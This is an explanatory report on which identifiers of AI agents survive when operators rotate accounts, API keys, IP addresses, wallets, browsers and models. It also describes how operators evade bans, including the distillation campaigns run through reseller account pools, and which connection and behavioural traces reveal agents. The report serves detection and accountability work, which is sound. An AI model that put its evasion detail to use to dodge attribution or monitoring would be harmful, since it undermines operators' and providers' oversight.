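# Which identifiers of an AI agent persist when its operators rotate the others

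## What an agent's identifiers are and what it means for one to persist

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness turns each of the model's outputs into an action, such as a search, a click or a payment, and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and decides its purpose, and the provider is the company that develops or hosts the model.

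Agents act on other people's systems, and those people often want to know which agent they are dealing with, whether they have met it before and who is responsible for it. They have to work this out from identifiers, which are anything observable that separates one agent, model, machine or operator from others. Operators can replace many of these whenever they like. Rotation means replacing an identifier with a new one while the same operator carries on. An identifier persists through a rotation if an observer can still read it afterwards and it matches what was there before. Persistence is therefore relative to a particular change, since an identifier may survive a change of network address but not a change of browser.

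### The layers of a running agent

Suppose an operator sets up an agent to buy limited-edition running shoes from an online shop that allows one pair per customer. The operator opens an account with a model provider and receives an API key, a secret string that the harness sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The harness runs on a laptop or a rented server and controls a browser, which connects to the shop from an IP address. The agent logs in to a customer account at the shop and pays with a card or a cryptocurrency wallet.

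| Layer | Who can replace it | Who can normally observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nobody: this is what stays the same | Whoever holds identity or billing records, if someone checked them |
| Shop account | The operator, within the shop's rules | The shop |
| Provider account and API key | The operator, within the provider's rules | The provider |
| Card or wallet | The operator, within the issuer's rules | The shop and the payment company; on a public blockchain, anyone |
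| Network address | The operator | The shop and the networks that carry the traffic |
| Browser or other client | The operator | The shop, in part |
| Harness | The operator | The operator; the provider sees the requests it sends |
| Model | The operator, by switching to another | The provider; others can only infer it from behaviour |
| Machine | The operator | Its owner or the cloud company; the shop sees very little |

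Every row but the first is replaceable, and an agent can keep its memory through the replacements. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents a system for this, built for ordinary users who want an assistant to outlast their laptop. It separates what must persist (a record of the agent's identity, its memory, and its own code and prompts) from what may change (the model, the harness, the host machine and the chat accounts). Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent to another host, switched it from Codex to Claude, which changed the model and harness together, and moved it to a different chat service. The agent kept its memory, code version and old task numbers. The identity record and memory are in private storage, which a shop cannot normally see. The code and prompts are open-source and reusable, so they do not identify a particular agent. Even if a shop could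 read the agent's internal name, it would do little to identify the agent because, as Zhao and Zhao point out, copying the directory to two servers produces two agents with the same identifier.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes an observability gap between the shop where an agent acts and the provider that runs its model. The shop has orders, addresses and timestamps but cannot see the model calls or the account behind them. The provider has the model calls and the account but cannot see what the agent did at the shop. Investigators can already connect the two sides in a single case, using platform records, financial trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues say the difficulty is doing so for a great many incidents at machine speed. They note that even the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face was attributed only when the victim's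 investigation was connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

### Linking and attribution

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the accountability problem, describes how an investigator may not know whom to investigate when an AI system causes an incident, and how nobody may know whom to contact to have a malfunctioning system shut down. In one scenario, a user's agent gathers recommendations across many websites and, without the user's knowledge, starts spamming forums and overloading services. A service can revoke the agent's access token and block its IP address, but the agent can still go on to new services, and a token from one service does not identify it at another. To address this, the paper proposes that agents carry issued IDs.

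The shoe shop faces a milder version of the problem. It closes an account for breaking the one-pair rule, and the next morning a new account places the same kind of order. The shop needs to know whether the same customer is behind both accounts, but it doesn't need the customer's name. This is linking, which means inferring that two identifiers or sessions belong to the same agent or operator. The investigator needs attribution, which means naming the operator or provider responsible.

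*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) makes much the same distinction. It separates correlation, which combines pieces of information about one individual, from identification, which ties information to a particular individual to infer who that is. It treats both as threats to privacy and shows how easily correlation can lead to identification. For example, a website without logins can identify its anonymous visitors by matching its records against those of a website that has logins. Similarly, if an observer has correctly linked fifty of an operator's sessions and one carries a verified identity, the observer can tie all fifty to that identity.

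Attribution also varies in what it identifies and how certain it must be. Clark and Landau argue in *Untangling Attribution* that the word can mean finding a machine's owner, its physical location, or the individual responsible, and that different situations call for different ones. To stop a flood of junk traffic, a defender wants the addresses of the attacking machines immediately, and a mistake may cut off an innocent user for a few minutes. To prosecute whoever directed the flood, the authorities need to identify a person, which can happen later but must meet a court's standard of proof. An FBI agent quoted in the paper said, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." An identifier reliable enough to justify refusing an order for shoes may therefore be far too weak to support an accusation.

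### What an identifier picks out

An identifier may refer to a session, an agent product, a model or an operator, and these are easy to confuse. A session is one continuous run, close to what Chan and colleagues call an instance, meaning a user together with a history of interaction. A product, such as a particular browsing agent, may have thousands of unrelated users.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make a related division and give each part a lifetime. A model keeps its identity until someone retrains it. A configured agent, meaning a model plus its instructions and tools, lasts for a session or a task. A running process is shorter-lived, and a delegated permission lasts as long as the grant. On their account, two deployments of the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) have the same model identity, however differently they behave.

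This is why knowing the model may reveal little about the operator. If the shoe-buying agent is proven to run on a certain popular model, every customer of that model is still a candidate. The proof rules out people without access to the model, but usually many candidates remain. If the model is a private variant that only a handful of people hold, the proof may nearly identify the operator. Even inferring the model from a product's behaviour is unreliable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably attribute a closed product's behaviour to its language model, because outsiders cannot separate the model's effect from that of the surrounding system, including how it selects each word.

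Accounts and keys each belong to somebody, but they identify credentials, and people share credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate entities with their own identities. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs don show whether the person or the software acted. When one agent delegates to another, which calls a third, the last service in the chain may be able to identify only the final agent, not the human who started the chain. An ordinary API key supplies perhaps one or two of the items that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists for a useful record: the agent instance, the operator, the authorising person or process,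 the available tools, the scope and duration of the permission, and enough evidence to reconstruct later actions.

### Where identifiers come from

Some identifiers are issued, such as a shop's account number, a provider's key, or a certificate signed by a certificate authority. The issuer can check the applicant first and revoke the identifier later, but revocation achieves little if the operator can apply for another.

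Other identifiers are signals that someone embeds on purpose. A provider may put a watermark, a statistical pattern detectable with a secret key, into the text its model writes. Chocron and colleagues propose that investigators place a distinctive string or feature in material the agent is about to read, then ask providers to search a short stretch of their logs for it.

The remaining identifiers are regularities that nobody created for identification, such as an agent's timing, how it moves through a page and the quirks of its browser. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, lets agents declare themselves by signing their requests, and that sites fall back on behaviour when agents do not. In the paper's experiments, the signal that revealed an agent came from the software that automates the browser, not from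 the model's reasoning. The signal therefore identifies a way of controlling a browser, which any number of operators may share. Sites can use such traces without anyone's permission, but a routine software update can alter them.

### Five questions for any identifier

1. What does it single out: a session, a product, a model, a machine, a credential or an operator?
2. Which changes does it survive? A claim that an identifier is "robust" means little until someone says whether the operator changed the account, the address, the harness, the model or the wording of the output.
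3. Who can read it? A signal that only the provider can detect does not help the shop unless the provider agrees to look.
4. Does it need the operator's cooperation? A signed declaration does. A timing pattern does not, although an operator may still try to disturb it.
5. Can someone forge it, so that another party appears responsible?

Chan and colleagues distinguish three forms of forgery: altering an ID in transit, inventing one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. They warn that relying heavily on IDs nobody can verify could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves. The wrong person can also be blamed without any forgery. Cooper and colleagues observe that blocking an IP address shared by many people punishes all of them for one person's abuse.

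An identifier that does well on one of the first two questions tends to do poorly on the other. An API key points to a single account but lasts only until the operator gets a new one. A model's weights stay the same however often the operator changes keys, but everyone who uses the model shares them.

### What a test result is worth

Published accuracy figures for identification depend heavily on the set of possible sources in the test. In a closed-set test, every candidate is known in advance, and the classifier only has to choose among them. In an open-set test, the true source may be one the classifier has not seen before, so it must be able to reject every known candidate. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, regard the open case as more realistic because training data can rarely cover every class. Researchers who study how to recognise websites from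 encrypted traffic make the same distinction. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, add that an open-world evaluation must account for how rare the visits of interest are.

Work on identifying agents commonly starts with a closed set. *FP-Agent* (2026) covers seven browsing agents and human visitors, and by its own account is not designed to recognise an unseen agent as a new class. The F1 score of its behaviour classifier (a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, maximum 1) also fell by up to 0.369 when the agents performed tasks absent from its training.

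*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) shows what an open-set failure can look like. The study trained a classifier on 17 AI image generators and held back 10 others. The classifier named the right generator 95.8% of the time among the known 17. With the unseen generators mixed in, it scored a respectable 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both naming known sources and rejecting unknown ones. It was worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants, which are models that someone had trained further from a known one. It confidently assigned these to a related model it knew, so an investigator would have no hint that the match was wrong.

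Rarity does its own damage, even to a good test. Suppose a test catches 95% of one operator's sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Suppose also that 1 session in 1,000 is the operator's. Among 100,000 sessions, 100 belong to the operator and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the remaining 99,900. Of 1,094 flagged sessions, 95 are correct, or about 9%. In general, with *p* for the share of sessions that are the operator's, *t* for the share of those the test catches and *f* for the false-positive rate:

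share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mainly on *f*. For nine in ten flags to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated that if about twenty of a million daily log records were due to intruders, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Much of the field still ignores this problem when testing detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated that a detector with a good overall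 score (0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one if attacks occurred in 2% of sessions. The same arithmetic applies when the target is a returning operator instead of a hijacked agent.

A mediocre identifier becomes useful when other evidence has already narrowed the search. If 1 session in 10 in the remaining group is the operator's, the test from the example is right about 91% of the time when it flags a session. Repeated flags can also help. If 1 account in 1,000 is the operator's and the test flags two separate sessions from one account, the chance that the account is the operator's rises to about 90%, but only if the test's mistakes are independent of each other. They often are not, because an innocent customer who uses the same browser and harness as the operator may trip the test on every visit.

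## Accounts, API keys, IP addresses and wallets

An operator needs an account, a key, a network address and a means of payment to do anything, and these are also the identifiers it can replace fastest. Replacing one ends its use but does not delete the issuer's record of it. Much of the linking described below relies on these records.

| Identifier | Who issues it | What a replacement costs | What record remains |
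|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The shop, model provider or other service | Whatever sign-up requires (an email address, a phone number, a card, sometimes proof of identity), plus anything tied to the old account | Sign-up details, payments, log-in addresses and activity, for as long as the service keeps them |
| API key | The provider, to an account holder | Nothing, under the same account | Which account held the key and what usage the provider billed to it |
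| IP address | A network operator, from blocks that a regional registry allocates | The price of another connection, server or relay | The network operator's log of which customer had the address and when, if it keeps one |
| Wallet address | Nobody: software generates it from a secret key | Nothing, apart from fees for moving money | Every transfer, permanently and in public on most blockchains |

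### Accounts, keys and network addresses

Changing an API key does the least to hide an operator, because an operator who replaces the key every hour under one account is still one customer to the provider. However, the account holder may not be the operator. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes resellers who use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, and in those cases the billing record is in the victim's name.

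An investigator can trace an IP address to a network operator through public registries, which show which company holds each block of addresses. Only that company can tell which customer was using an address at a given moment. If many customers share the address, the company also needs the exact time and port number of the connection. If the traffic came through a relay, the address identifies the relay's operator, and the investigator has to start again from there. The browser and the connection leave other traces, which may persist after the address changes.

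An account is harder to replace, partly because the operator loses what is attached to it. A shop account, for example, may have higher limits because of its order history. Model providers have begun to tie more to the account on purpose. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that Claude's reasoning reaches a developer's software as an encrypted block. The software sends the block back with the next message so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. On several recent models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic's reasons include protecting privacy and making it harder for people who harvest transcripts to move them to new accounts after a ban.

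New accounts may also be more restricted than old ones. On some Claude models, API accounts created since 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning, though older accounts still can. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. A rule like this makes each replacement account less useful than the one it replaces, even if Anthropic does not recognise the operator.

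### Wallets

Software can produce any number of addresses from the secret keys in a cryptocurrency wallet, so an operator can use a new address for every payment. But each new address starts empty, and the transfer that funds it stays on the ledger. An observer who learns one owner's name years later can still link addresses that looked unrelated at the time.

Suppose the shoe-buying operator has 3 coins at one Bitcoin address and 4 at another, and a pair of shoes costs 6. The payment uses both amounts as inputs, sends 6 to the shop and returns 1, less a fee, to a new address as change. This normally requires the keys to both input addresses, so an observer can infer that they have the same owner. The change belongs to that owner too, but the ledger does not label it as change, so the observer has to guess which of the two outputs was the payment.

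According to *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (2021), grouping addresses by shared inputs is highly accurate, and most analysis of Bitcoin transactions still relies on it. This method can fail when several people deliberately pay through one joint transaction. The paper describes grouping by change address as much less accurate.

The error rate depends on the rule the observer uses to guess which output is the change. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many such rules on transactions whose change address was already clear. One rule selects the less round output, on the assumption that people tend to pay round amounts. The loosest version of this rule found the change in 46.7% of the transactions and chose the wrong output in 1.2%. The strictest version was wrong in only 0.1%, but it found the change in just 10.7%. Another rule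 selects an output if the transaction that later spends it has the same number of outputs as the original payment. It found the change in 28.3% and was wrong in 12.9%.

If each transaction has one payment and one change output, the loose round-number rule was right about 97.5% of the time when it gave an answer, and the output-count rule about 69%. An accuracy of 97.5% is good for a single guess, but an investigator who follows money through 50 payments needs 50 correct guesses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about 28%. A wrong guess can also do more damage than a missed one, because it merges all the addresses correctly linked to one owner with those of another.

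Among transactions whose change was still unknown, the rules picked out a single candidate in only 3% to 57% of cases, depending on the rule. The error rates may also be too low for these transactions, since an owner whose change is easy to confirm has probably left more evidence than most.

These numbers don't apply directly to an agent that pays with a dollar-backed token on Ethereum. Ethereum keeps a running balance for each address, so an ordinary payment has no combined inputs and no change. Observers have to rely on other evidence, such as which address funded which. On any blockchain, even a perfect grouping of addresses shows only that they have a common owner. The owner's name has to come from someone who dealt with them, such as an exchange that checked their identity document or a shop that shipped them an order.

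### Resellers

The best evidence on replacing accounts in bulk comes from China's trade in access to American AI models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially there, so developers buy access through resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station forwards a customer's request to the provider through an account it controls, then returns the answer. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that the provider sees the station's IP address, not the customer's.

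Qian describes a supply chain in which some businesses supply accounts, others supply phone numbers or payment services, and transfer stations sell the resulting access. Almost nobody runs the whole chain. When a provider shuts down one station, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

Customers often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. That discount is a poor measure of what an account costs, because resellers have other ways to make money. Some charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. Some Chinese developers say the real profit is in selling records of customers' conversations, though Qian could not verify how widespread this is. Low prices suggest that bans have not yet made the business unprofitable.

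Qian lists students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary software developers among the customers, most of whom are not AI companies. A reseller's account may therefore carry one customer's attempt to copy a model alongside another's homework. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial API services in use across 187 research papers, and found little public information about who ran them. Eleven of the 17 were built on open-source redistribution software, mostly one program and its derivative. This software handles keys, routes requests and retries failed ones automatically. Two unrelated resellers may look alike to a provider because they installed the same software.

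### The campaigns to copy models

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In the disputed cases, companies allegedly collected another company's outputs on a huge scale without permission and replaced accounts as the provider closed them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced banned ones, within hours according to Just Security.

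Anthropic made further accusations in a June letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*) and in a September report on several more campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's own counts.

| Accused company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | About 24,000 in total | Over 16 million |
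| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day episode | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day episode | Over 3.4 million |
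| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Not given | Over 12.1 million |

The Alibaba case includes the clearest example of a rotation. Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts. When it banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic could still recognise the traffic as Alibaba's, so something other than the accounts had persisted, but the report does not specify what. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three companies were using the same resellers.

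OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a different kind of campaign, with the earliest activity dated to the first week of July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern of extraction. The article puts the number of suspicious users at 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

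That is an average of four prompts per user over two days. At Alibaba's peak, a little over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. A limit on each account's usage might catch the Alibaba accounts, but it would miss users who sent four prompts each. To find those users, a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are asking for the same thing. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign of copying.

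### How the companies connected the accounts

Anthropic's February post outlines how it connected many accounts to a named company. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which is evidence that the accounts were linked to each other. To attribute them to DeepSeek, Anthropic relied on request metadata, the information sent with a request besides the prompt, and says it traced accounts to specific researchers there.

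Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. It also cites correlated IP addresses and, in some cases, matching observations from other companies. According to Anthropic, the operators replaced many accounts but kept some of their payment cards, schedules and prompts, and left details in their requests that pointed to particular employees.

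These signals differ in strength. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try new models, so the switch means little without a comparison with them. Shared cards and IP addresses are better evidence of a common source, but the source may be a reseller. If a reseller pays for 500 accounts with one card, the card links all 500 to the reseller but doesn't show which customer sent a given prompt. Metadata that names a company's employee can identify the customer behind a reseller if it is genuine and nobody else could have put it there. Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders can't check either condition.

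Some of the alleged copying left the provider with even less evidence of who was behind it. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of transcripts does not need a Claude account, so the provider's logs show only the people who held the original conversations. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and they had no way of knowing. The content of those requests pointed to the customers, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company.

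### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate. It also doesn't explain how many matching signals it requires, or how often the same signals would match an innocent company that uses the same reseller. OpenAI disclosed less. It said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it did not know whether all of the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Publishing a signal helps operators avoid it, but readers can't verify the attributions without that evidence.

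The accusers compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on chips. This commercial interest is a reason to want confirmation from someone with separate evidence, but it does not make the claims false. Anthropic's statements are specific, and making a false claim about named companies would be risky.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government was likely aware. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as heavily championing the investigation. If the agencies relied mainly on the two companies' logs, their agreement with the companies is not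 independent evidence.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies place DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have given too early an end date. Even so, the list can't be relied on as a precise record.

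According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. That description is true of distillation in general, but it does not answer the claim that these companies used thousands of false accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment by the time it published its article.

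Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba show how much a total can depend on when and how a company counts. The June letter gives 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 640,000 a day. The September report gives over 151 million for May to July, or about 1.6 million a day, and the two periods overlap by five weeks. The counts could both be complete if traffic after 5 June averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day, which is possible given a peak of nearly 3 million. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later linked traffic that it had missed in June. The account numbers are harder to compare because the letter gives more than 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives the size of only one of the two main pools.

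A larger gap is that the published cases leave out campaigns that nobody linked. If an operator's accounts shared no card, schedule or distinctive prompt that the provider noticed, the provider would have counted them as separate customers. The published cases therefore show that an operator can replace thousands of accounts and still be caught, but not how often rotation works. Users wrongly linked to a campaign are also hard to count. A ban on a reseller's accounts cuts off its ordinary customers too, who may have broken Anthropic's rules without having anything to do with distillation.

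### Sharing signals between companies

The agencies recommend that AI companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They say the accused companies spread their requests over several services and switch automatically when one blocks them, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. A card or a pattern of prompts that appears a few times at one provider may prove common when three providers compare records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared information about its case with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

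The agencies also suggest that a provider watch its own service for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These are good signs of resale but much weaker evidence about who is buying, and a busy legitimate start-up could trigger all of them. Sharing flags between companies makes such mistakes more harmful, because one company's wrong flag could lead several others to refuse the same customer.

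### What the October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact measure, with 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted than before (a token is a word or part of a word).

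This claim is about how much reasoning escaped. It does not mean that Anthropic now identifies 90% to 99% of the operators or links replacement accounts more accurately. Harvesting could fall to zero without Anthropic identifying any operator.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes limits on who can edit or reuse Claude's reasoning, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This low error rate is for detecting requests that look like extraction, which any customer might attempt, not for identifying accounts that belong to the same operator.

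Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Resellers can replace an account within hours, so fast bans alone will not stop them. The restrictions on reasoning reduce what each new account can collect. 许 reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. An operator limited to summaries gets a less useful copy however many accounts it opens, and Anthropic does not need to know who the operator is.

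## Traces of how an agent connects and browses

Suppose the operator of the shoe-buying agent replaces its account, card and IP address, and the agent returns to the shop. The new details don't match the shop's records. However, the agent's browser has to send information about itself to load a page, and the agent leaves further traces as it clicks and types. An operator who opens a new account has no particular reason to also change the browser, harness or model, so these traces may be the same as before.

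### What the shop can record during a visit

The browser first sets up an encrypted connection using the TLS protocol. Its opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, along with some optional features. Different programs send different lists, so the shop can condense the list into a short code and compare it with the codes of earlier visitors. JA3 and JA4 are two common formats for this code. Chrome shuffles part of its list, and JA4 sorts that part so the code stays the same.

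*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the connections of six agent systems that all used Chrome or a close relative of it. The opening messages of these connections were almost identical. The most useful difference was the order of preferred encryption methods, which split the agents into two groups. That order probably came from the computer rather than the agent, because Chrome's order depends on whether the processor has hardware for a particular method.

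Each page request carries headers, short fields that give details such as the browser's name and version, the preferred language and the purpose of the request. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent harness, two headers gave conflicting information about the browser. In 89% of requests from Browser Use, another harness, the headers had a combination of values that no real browser would send. The headers from a third harness, Skyvern, looked much more like those of a person's browser.

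When the page loads, code on it can read browser attributes such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. It can also log every click, scroll and key press, with the time in milliseconds. The log might show the agent's pointer jumping to the search box without crossing the screen, the words "size 9" appearing all at once, and then a four-second pause while the model works out what to do next. A recurring pattern like this is a behavioural signature if a classifier can recognise it.

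### How a classifier makes a guess

Because no two visits produce the same log, the shop reduces each visit to a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as the average pause between clicks or the share of clicks that landed on links. It then trains a classifier on visits whose source it already knows. The classifier finds combinations of features that separate one source from another.

The main studies of browsing agents use collections of decision trees. A decision tree applies a sequence of simple tests, such as whether the average pause is longer than two seconds and then whether the visitor pressed any keys, until it reaches a named source. A single tree makes many mistakes, so the classifier combines the results of many trees and picks the source with the highest total.

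A classifier learns to name whatever researchers used to label its training visits, such as the product or the model behind each visit. None of the studies below labelled visits by operator.

### Recognising the product

Kang and colleagues built a website to test how visitors handle different controls, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. They sent six agent systems through its seven pages 30 times each, with the same instructions. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on the same OpenAI model. The other three were computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

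The table shows how well the paper's system, MARK, identified visitors from each kind of evidence. The right-hand column averages the paper's F1 scores for the six agents only, because the crawlers were easy to recognise and raised the accuracy for timing, connections and headers.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Average F1 for the six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.84 |
| TLS connection | 76.7% | 0.58 |
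| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All combined | 100% | 1.00 |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost the same at the network level. The classifier never recognised Google's Gemini from the connection or the headers alone, but it could separate all three agents by how they used the mouse and keyboard. MARK's average F1 passed 0.6 just three requests into a visit, mostly because of the connection and headers, as the agent had barely touched the page by then.

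The perfect score comes from a closed-set test of only 210 visits by agents and people. Even if those were a fair sample of future visits, zero mistakes in 210 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%. At that rate, false matches could outnumber real ones when the target is rare.

The visits were also unusually alike. Every agent had the same instructions and was meant to open the same pages in the same order. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. MARK's features include which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could partly rely on a missing page. All the human visitors used the researchers' laptop, so recognising a human from the connection partly meant recognising that laptop.

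Kang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on features that might reveal a particular machine. Removing those features lowered the overall F1 from 0.74 to 0.71 for connections and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, and the combined score stayed at 1. They did not test MARK on later versions of the agents or on an agent whose operator tried to disguise it. They expect imitating human behaviour to be fairly expensive but have not measured this.

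*FP-Agent* has far more data, with 1,000 visits from each of seven browsing agents and visits from 56 students. On a test site, the visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Browser attributes alone gave an F1 of about 0.8, and behaviour gave 0.999.

Browser attributes did worse because they mostly describe the machine. OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all reported the same attributes when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier confused them. The students used their own computers and produced 57 different sets of attributes. Skyvern also ran locally, but it replaced the real screen size and time zone with fixed values that were the same on a Mac and a Linux computer.

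These attributes might connect several accounts that an operator runs from one unusual laptop, even though they reveal little about the agent. This would not work for a product that runs on its provider's servers. Manus, for example, used one type of remote machine in about 97% of its visits, and unrelated customers could get the same type.

The agents' behaviour in *FP-Agent* came largely from the harness. Skyvern's source code makes it insert most of a long text at once and type only the last 20 characters. Browser Use is programmed to pause for 18 milliseconds between keys, but the pauses measured on the website averaged about 5, probably because the browser processed the key presses in bursts.

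The two studies together support this. In *FP-Agent*, Claude for Chrome normally filled in a text box without pressing any keys, while in Kang and colleagues' test, Anthropic's computer-use agent typed one character at a time. Both ran on Claude models, but a shop that had learned to recognise one by its typing would fail to recognise the other.

An operator's instructions can also change how an agent enters text. When the forum task asked the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude for Chrome switched to key presses, but none of the other agents changed their method.

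The behavioural classifier in *FP-Agent* did much worse on tasks it had not seen. Adding browser attributes limited the loss in F1 to 0.07, because they don't depend on the task. The loss may be larger on a real website, because the agents that ran locally used the same few computers in training and testing, while real visits would come from the same products running on thousands of other machines.

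Product updates could cause further losses. Most of the commercial agents changed little during the experiment, but ChatGPT Agent produced several sets of browser attributes over time, probably because of changes OpenAI made.

*FP-Agent* also tested Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents completed their tasks anyway. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. A website that depends on these controls may therefore recognise very few of the agents that a research classifier can identify.

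### Watching encrypted traffic
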